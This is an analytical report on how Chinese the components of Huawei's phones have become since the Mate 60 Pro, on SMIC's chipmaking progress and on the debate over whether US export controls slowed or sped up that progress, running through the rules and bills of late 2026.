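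By then the claim had also reached English readers. Sohail, writing for Wccftech, attributed the 90% to an examination by Fomalhaut of the Pura 70, Pura 70 Pro and Pura 70 Pro+. The figure is similar to the one Chinese media had given for the Mate 60 Pro a few months earlier, and it had no better basis. TechInsights' count of 33 in 69 contradicts 90% as a share of the number of components, and as a share of cost the figure is hard to reconcile with the 57% that Fomalhaut later found in the Mate 70 Pro, a newer phone with more Chinese memory.

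### Chinese memory and the parts that stayed foreign

Memory was the largest identifiable foreign item that Huawei could still replace after the Mate 60 Pro, and it did so in stages. The Pura 70 Pro used flash storage packaged by HiSilicon instead of SK hynix flash, but its DRAM still came from SK hynix, according to PhoneArena's *Teardown of Huawei's new Pura 70 Pro shows the company is getting*. SK hynix again said it had suspended all transactions with Huawei, and PhoneArena inferred that Huawei was using up old stock.

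Nikkei's later teardown found Chinese suppliers for both kinds of memory, with DRAM from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and flash from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Kashio concluded that almost all the key components were Chinese and that Huawei was close to complete domestic production. That conclusion warrants some caution because his firm, Fomalhaut, attributed 57% of the Pura 80 Pro's $380 parts cost to China, or about $217, leaving $163 that it did not.

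The cameras may explain part of that remainder. TechInsights' *Huawei Pura 80 Teardown* reports that camera hardware was the largest cost category in the cheaper, base-model Pura 80, ahead of the processor. The public summary does not identify the supplier of the image sensors, so we can only guess which country they came from.

Huawei did not replace foreign memory in every phone at once. The base Pura 80, which Huawei released in June 2025, after the Mate 70 Pro, had Chinese DRAM, but its flash storage and memory controller came from a South Korean supplier. A single share for "Huawei phones" in a given year therefore does not show differences between models in the same family.

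The two firms' cost estimates are not interchangeable either. TechInsights put the direct manufacturing cost of the base Pura 80 at $387.38, slightly more than Fomalhaut's $380 for the components of the more expensive Pro. Memory prices have also been volatile. When Huawei bought Korean memory, a price rise lowered the Chinese share. An extra $20 would have brought the Mate 60 Pro down from 47% to 45%. The same rise would now increase the share, because the suppliers, CXMT and YMTC, are Chinese.

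### Huawei's all-Chinese products of 2026

In September 2026 Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that it says uses no American technology. The chip is in the Mate XT 2, which folds in two places and costs the equivalent of $2,979. Huawei bases its claim on the chip's design, because the processor cores, graphics unit and AI unit are all its own, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro το νέο της chip χωρίς αμερικανική τεχνολογία* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr.

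Even when a chip's design uses no American technology, its production chain may still depend on foreign equipment, as Bertonzin (2026) points out in *Huawei desafia os EUA com novo chip top para celular*. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that analysts who took apart an earlier flagship processor, the Kirin 9030, placed it on SMIC's 7nm-class N+3 process. Identifying the process shows where a chip was made, but not who supplied the manufacturing equipment.

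Huawei made a similarly broad claim in 2019, when it declared its phones free of American parts (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). But Fomalhaut found American semiconductors in that year's Mate 30, and more of them in the Mate 40E.

On 5 November 2026 Huawei followed the phone chip with a desktop computer, the Qingyun HM650, presented as the first PC with a "domestic rate" of 100%. DoNews' *华为发布首个国产化率100%的电脑* reports that the chips, operating system and AI software are all Chinese. Kommersant's *Huawei представила компьютер без иностранных комплектующих* (2026) reports that Huawei says the machine has a certificate for this rate. Neither article explains how the certifiers calculated the rate, so it cannot be compared with Fomalhaut's 57%.

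Tom's Hardware's *Huawei develops 'entirely Chinese' homegrown desktop PC system* says it is unclear whether the machine is entirely domestic, and that its memory is "probably" CXMT's. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Huawei Says It's Made a 100% Chinese PC* (2026), reports that Huawei says local companies made every component, but that it is unclear whether all the designs are Chinese. The Mate 40E, by contrast, had a Chinese-designed processor made in a Taiwanese factory.

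Huawei has a commercial reason to want a Chinese component share of 100%. Beijing has ordered government bodies to replace PCs that run Windows on Intel-type processors with Chinese alternatives, and one agency has reportedly signed up for 600 of the new machines.

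## What the phone was taken to show about US controls, 2023 to 2026

Most of the political reaction to the Mate 60 Pro came in September 2023 and was about the processor. Nikkei published the 47% estimate two months later, after officials and members of Congress had taken their positions. The clearest interpretations of the figure came from Nikkei, which treated the higher Chinese share as rapid progress under US restrictions, and from Kashio, who was surprised that China had caught up in five years.

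Later policy writers mostly used figures other than the teardown's. A month after the teardown, Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, cited TechInsights' estimate that half to two-thirds of the Mate 60 Pro's silicon was domestic. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* uses a count of parts in the later Pura 70, with 33 from China and 5 from elsewhere. TechInsights counted 69 parts in that phone, so the other 31 presumably had no identified origin.

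### The argument over the chip in September 2023

CSIS reports that editorials in Chinese state media said the phone showed "how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been". The argument had some merit, since the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to processes less advanced than 14nm, and less than a year later Huawei was selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7nm chip.

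Launching the phone during Raimondo's visit added to the effect. Paul Triolo, in CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, says his sources told him that pressure "from the highest levels" made Huawei release the phone then, over the company's objections. If they were right, the date reflects the message Beijing wanted to send more than Huawei's readiness to supply the phone in quantity.

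The US government focused on the quantity and quality of China's chips. On 19 September Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale, and in April 2024 she called the Huawei chip "years behind" American ones. Her statements don't contradict the editorials, which were about whether SMIC could make the chip at all.

Schleich and Reinsch's commentary for CSIS gives the reasoning behind her position. Repeated DUV exposures tie up machines and ruin chips, so they expected SMIC's 7nm production to be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term. They also thought the lack of EUV machines put a "hard stop" on anything smaller. TSMC had been making 7nm chips at full scale since 2019, which put SMIC four to five years behind.

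Hogan also points out that SMIC could already make 7nm chips before the October 2022 rules, so it was never realistic to expect the rules to remove that ability. A fairer test is how far SMIC advanced afterwards, and in late 2023 it was still trying to raise its 7nm output. Her evidence on volume is weaker, because she takes the phone selling out almost at once as a sign of limited stock, but high demand would have had the same result.

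### Late rules and weak enforcement

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a group of colleagues in writing to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They argued that American technology is so widespread in chipmaking that the new chip itself suggested a violation, and said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by the bureau's failure to write and enforce effective rules. They wanted a full economic blockade of Huawei and SMIC and criminal prosecution of their executives.

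Gregory Allen, who wrote the longer CSIS paper on the phone, agreed that SMIC had probably violated US export controls. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei also covers transfers inside China, and it applies no matter when a factory bought its American machines. SMIC's sale of the chips to Huawei therefore seems to have broken the rule even if SMIC had acquired every machine legally. Nobody has settled whether it did acquire them all legally.

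Allen put more of the blame on timing and drafting than McCaul did. He argued that SMIC had been able to buy most of what it needed because its 2020 listing was loosely worded and Dutch and Japanese controls came late. In his account, Washington repeatedly made the mistake of imposing controls that were threatening enough to make Chinese companies stockpile and look for replacements, but too weak to stop them from succeeding. He also doubted that McCaul's approach would work, because even a complete ban on US sales to SMIC might not close its advanced plants. He saw a clear path to closing them only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands cut off several categories of exports, especially raw materials, at the same time and without warning.

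Congress was also partly responsible for enforcement. Allen noted that it was about to refuse the export-control bureau the money it needed to keep up with inflation, while Chinese buyers could probably set up shell companies faster than the bureau could find them.

The memory maker YMTC is a useful test of the "too weak" argument because Washington restricted it much more tightly than SMIC. The controls set YMTC back but did not stop it. In December 2022 Commerce imposed a presumption of denial on licenses to supply it with anything subject to US export rules, and YMTC had to give up plans for a 232-layer flash chip, at least for a time. But it had started preparing in 2019, with more than 800 people working full time on removing American technology, and its flash later turned up in Huawei's flagships.

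### Foreign machines behind a Chinese chip

Allen's most important point for interpreting the 47% is that a chip can be designed and made by Chinese companies and still depend on foreign tools. His sources estimate that Chinese toolmakers could supply less than 10% of the equipment in a 7nm plant, counted by type of machine rather than by value. A plant needs nearly every type, because a wafer that cannot go through one essential step is useless.

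The argument about design software is that Huawei could hardly have finished its own 7nm tools in time to design the phone's processor with them. It announced its 14nm tools only five months before the phone went on sale, and designing a complex processor takes far longer than that.

The 10% figure came from unnamed experts and describes 2023, by which time Chinese toolmakers were already gaining market share. Doug Fuller of the Copenhagen Business School, cited by Allen, estimated that their share of the Chinese market rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, though overwhelmingly in equipment for older chips. AMEC, a leading toolmaker, said in August 2023 that it was developing 35 etching tools for advanced DRAM and had 14 in mass production. An industry source told Allen that the rest were at least two to five years from mass production.

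A component share does not measure this dependence, because a teardown counts the value of the parts in the phone, not the machines used to make them. If SMIC had made the same chip at the same price entirely on Chinese machines, the share would still have been 47%. Pirated design software would not affect the calculation either, since it adds nothing to the price. The dependence would appear in the figure only if SMIC's machines stopped and Huawei had to buy a foreign processor.

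The share can miss Chinese progress for the same reason. Hogan points out that Huawei had designed four of the processor's eight CPU cores, its graphics unit and its AI unit, where it had previously relied on designs from the British company Arm. This reduced Huawei's dependence on foreign designs, but it would not have changed the share if Fomalhaut had already counted HiSilicon's older chips as Chinese.

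A good reply to Allen is that the 47% Chinese component share matters because each foreign part Huawei replaces is one fewer that Washington can withhold. The effect is immediate, unlike that of equipment controls. The 2020 rules stopped LG Display and Samsung from supplying screens, but once BOE made them, Washington could no longer deprive Huawei of screens by blocking foreign suppliers. Domestic production of radio chips and memory had the same effect for those parts.

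But by then very little of this pressure came through American parts, because they had made up only 3% of the cost of the Mate 40 Pro. After 2020, Huawei mainly removed pressure that Washington exerted through its allies' companies. Washington could still put pressure on the factories, but a cutoff there takes longer to hurt because installed machines keep running until they need parts or service. The rise to 47% therefore mattered for US policy, but it did not undermine Allen's main point.

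### Did the sanctions cause the switch?

*Backfire* (Balbontin 2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that the controls backfired. Balbontin argues that the sanctions made Huawei more innovative and took revenue from its American suppliers. Huawei built its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and said that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. It remained the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with a market share about two percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2018.

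Balbontin estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. American suppliers accounted for about a third of Huawei's operating costs before the restrictions, and he assumes that this share fell to 15%. Anecdotal evidence suggests a lower share, so the estimate is cautious. His four scenarios run from $33.9 billion to $46.9 billion. In the lowest, Huawei would have dropped all American technology by 2027 anyway.

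Some of the business went to other US allies. Huawei replaced chip-testing machines from the American company Teradyne with those of its Japanese rival Advantest, whose world market share rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024. This is strong evidence that the United States lost business by acting alone, but it does not show that the controls made Huawei stronger.

Balbontin's own history of the company makes that second claim harder to defend. He dates Huawei's preparations to 2012, when a congressional report attacked its business practices and its ties to the Chinese military. HiSilicon had at least 120 chip designs by then. Huawei's research spending more than tripled in real terms between 2013 and 2020. In 2015, four years before the United States listed it, Huawei formed a venture with SMIC, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre Imec to develop 14nm production. HiSilicon's Kirin 710A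 became the first commercial chip from SMIC's 14nm process in 2020.

The 2020 rules clearly changed which foundry made Huawei's best processors. While TSMC was willing to make them, Huawei had little reason to use a less advanced one. Without the rules, the company's 2023 flagship would probably have had a better processor, made in Taiwan, and perhaps much the same Chinese component share.

The display is just as hard to attribute to sanctions. The Korean suppliers' withdrawal pushed Huawei towards BOE, but the P30 Pro, which went on sale shortly before the May 2019 listing, already had a BOE screen. Sanctions might have restored or sped up a change that was coming anyway, and a teardown of one phone cannot show which parts Huawei would have used without them.

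Allen (2025) makes a similar point using other industries in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. China came to dominate solar-cell production although the United States put no export controls on the equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys more than 95% of its parts locally, according to a Chinese state newspaper he quotes. A high domestic share can therefore come from industrial policy, a large market and foreign investment, without sanctions.

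Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, but says this doesn't show that they made it arrive sooner. The controls also took tools and customers away from Chinese companies. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might have been at or near the world's best by 2025 if they had been able to buy such equipment. He concludes that controls have "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies at different times. That seems right, though his counterfactual is no easier to check than Balbontin's.

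*Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?*, by Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, compares Huawei's phone sales and prices in the United States and Europe with those of other Chinese brands, using quarterly data from 2010 to 2020. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, Huawei's sales fell by 74.1% and its prices by 19.5% relative to the other brands. Falling prices and sales together point to weaker demand, which fits the loss of Google's apps and the expected loss of 5G. In the paper's model, consumers would pay an average of $55.90 for Google's services and $275.70 for 5G.

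The 74.1% figure probably overstates the direct damage, because Xiaomi was in the comparison group and also gained many of the customers Huawei lost. Still, the effect was large, and European consumers bore much of it. Their estimated losses in the model were $1.31 billion if Huawei lost both technologies for all its existing phones, or $0.75 billion after accounting for the sale of Honor. The study shows that the sanctions harmed Huawei's phone business, but it cannot show whether they sped up Chinese chipmaking, because its data end before the Mate 60 Pro and exclude China, where Google's services were already partly blocked.

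### Huawei's recovery and SMIC's next process

Raimondo's "no evidence" was soon out of date. Huawei's share of Chinese phone sales had fallen from 38% in 2020 to about 5% in 2021, partly because it sold Honor. By April 2025 it was back to about 18%, virtually level with Xiaomi, according to Balbontin. Its worldwide share had recovered to 4% by December 2024. The 240 million phones Huawei sold in 2019 were 20% of the world market, so 4% of a market that size is about 48 million phones a year, which is well below Huawei's earlier sales but still production at scale.

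Schleich and Reinsch argued that 7nm production was unprofitable and that this would limit it. It is still unknown whether the chips made money, but even if they did not, the losses may not have limited production, because the central and Shenzhen governments have given Huawei about $30 billion to buy two chip plants and build at least three more.

The prediction that SMIC would struggle to get past 7nm has proved more accurate. SMIC used its next process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones. TechInsights called N+3 a "scaled extension" of N+2 and found it substantially less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*. SMIC made the chip with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

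The research firm SemiAnalysis took the same chip apart in 2026. Its tightest wiring repeats every 32.5 nm, closer together than on Intel's newest process, 18A (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*). One DUV exposure can print lines only about 72 nm apart, so even splitting the pattern between two masks would not achieve this spacing. This is impressive work with old machines, but transistor density depends on more than wiring, and N+3 was 38% behind 18A on overall density.

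*Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) reports that Huawei launched the Mate 90 with the Kirin 9030 in October 2026. The cheapest model in Huawei's new flagship line therefore had a processor made on a less dense process than the TSMC 5nm process the company had used six years earlier. This suggests that SMIC's lag behind TSMC has not shrunk since 2023, and may have grown.

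Huawei has partly worked around the problem by stacking circuits, which shortens the connections without shrinking the transistors. It did this in the Kirin 9050 Pro for the top Mate 90 model, and Bùi calls the results impressive in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. When the Kirin 9030 came out, Tom's Hardware had written that advanced packaging "does not really work for mobile". A gap in manufacturing does not translate directly into an equal gap in phone performance.

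### Phone chips and AI chips

The phone worried American officials partly because the same factories can make artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, was made with TSMC's 7nm process. Allen calculated in the CSIS paper that a plant processing 35,000 wafers a month could supply 231 million phones a year at a perfect yield, or perhaps 10 million AI chips even at a low yield. AI chips are much larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. Each wafer SMIC uses for Kirin phone chips leaves one fewer for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

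Besides using SMIC, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million pieces of silicon for Ascend processors, according to CSIS. Each Ascend 910C contains two pieces, so that would be enough for a million processors. This suggests that SMIC could not supply all the AI chips Huawei wanted, though Huawei may have preferred TSMC's quality.

### US controls after the phone

The US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone's launch and before Nikkei published its 47% estimate. The new rules added companies to the Entity List and closed gaps in the restrictions on chips and equipment. In May 2024 the government revoked the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm had been selling some chips to Huawei, and in December 2024 it tightened the controls again. None of this stopped N+3, but N+3 is a poor test of the later rules because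 SMIC had bought the foreign equipment for it before 2022.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is mostly about AI chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI chip, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This second change addresses the weakness that Huawei's shell companies reportedly exploited at TSMC. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

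Congress was considering further controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months.

The MATCH Act is the proposal closest to Allen's argument about foreign machines. It would restrict immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC needs for 7nm, as well as support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls.

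The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France and three other EU countries have backed the Dutch objections. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said Europe's controls were effective and had "no leakage". That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the American complaint, because SMIC could buy many of its DUV machines legally and the bill is meant to stop it from using them.
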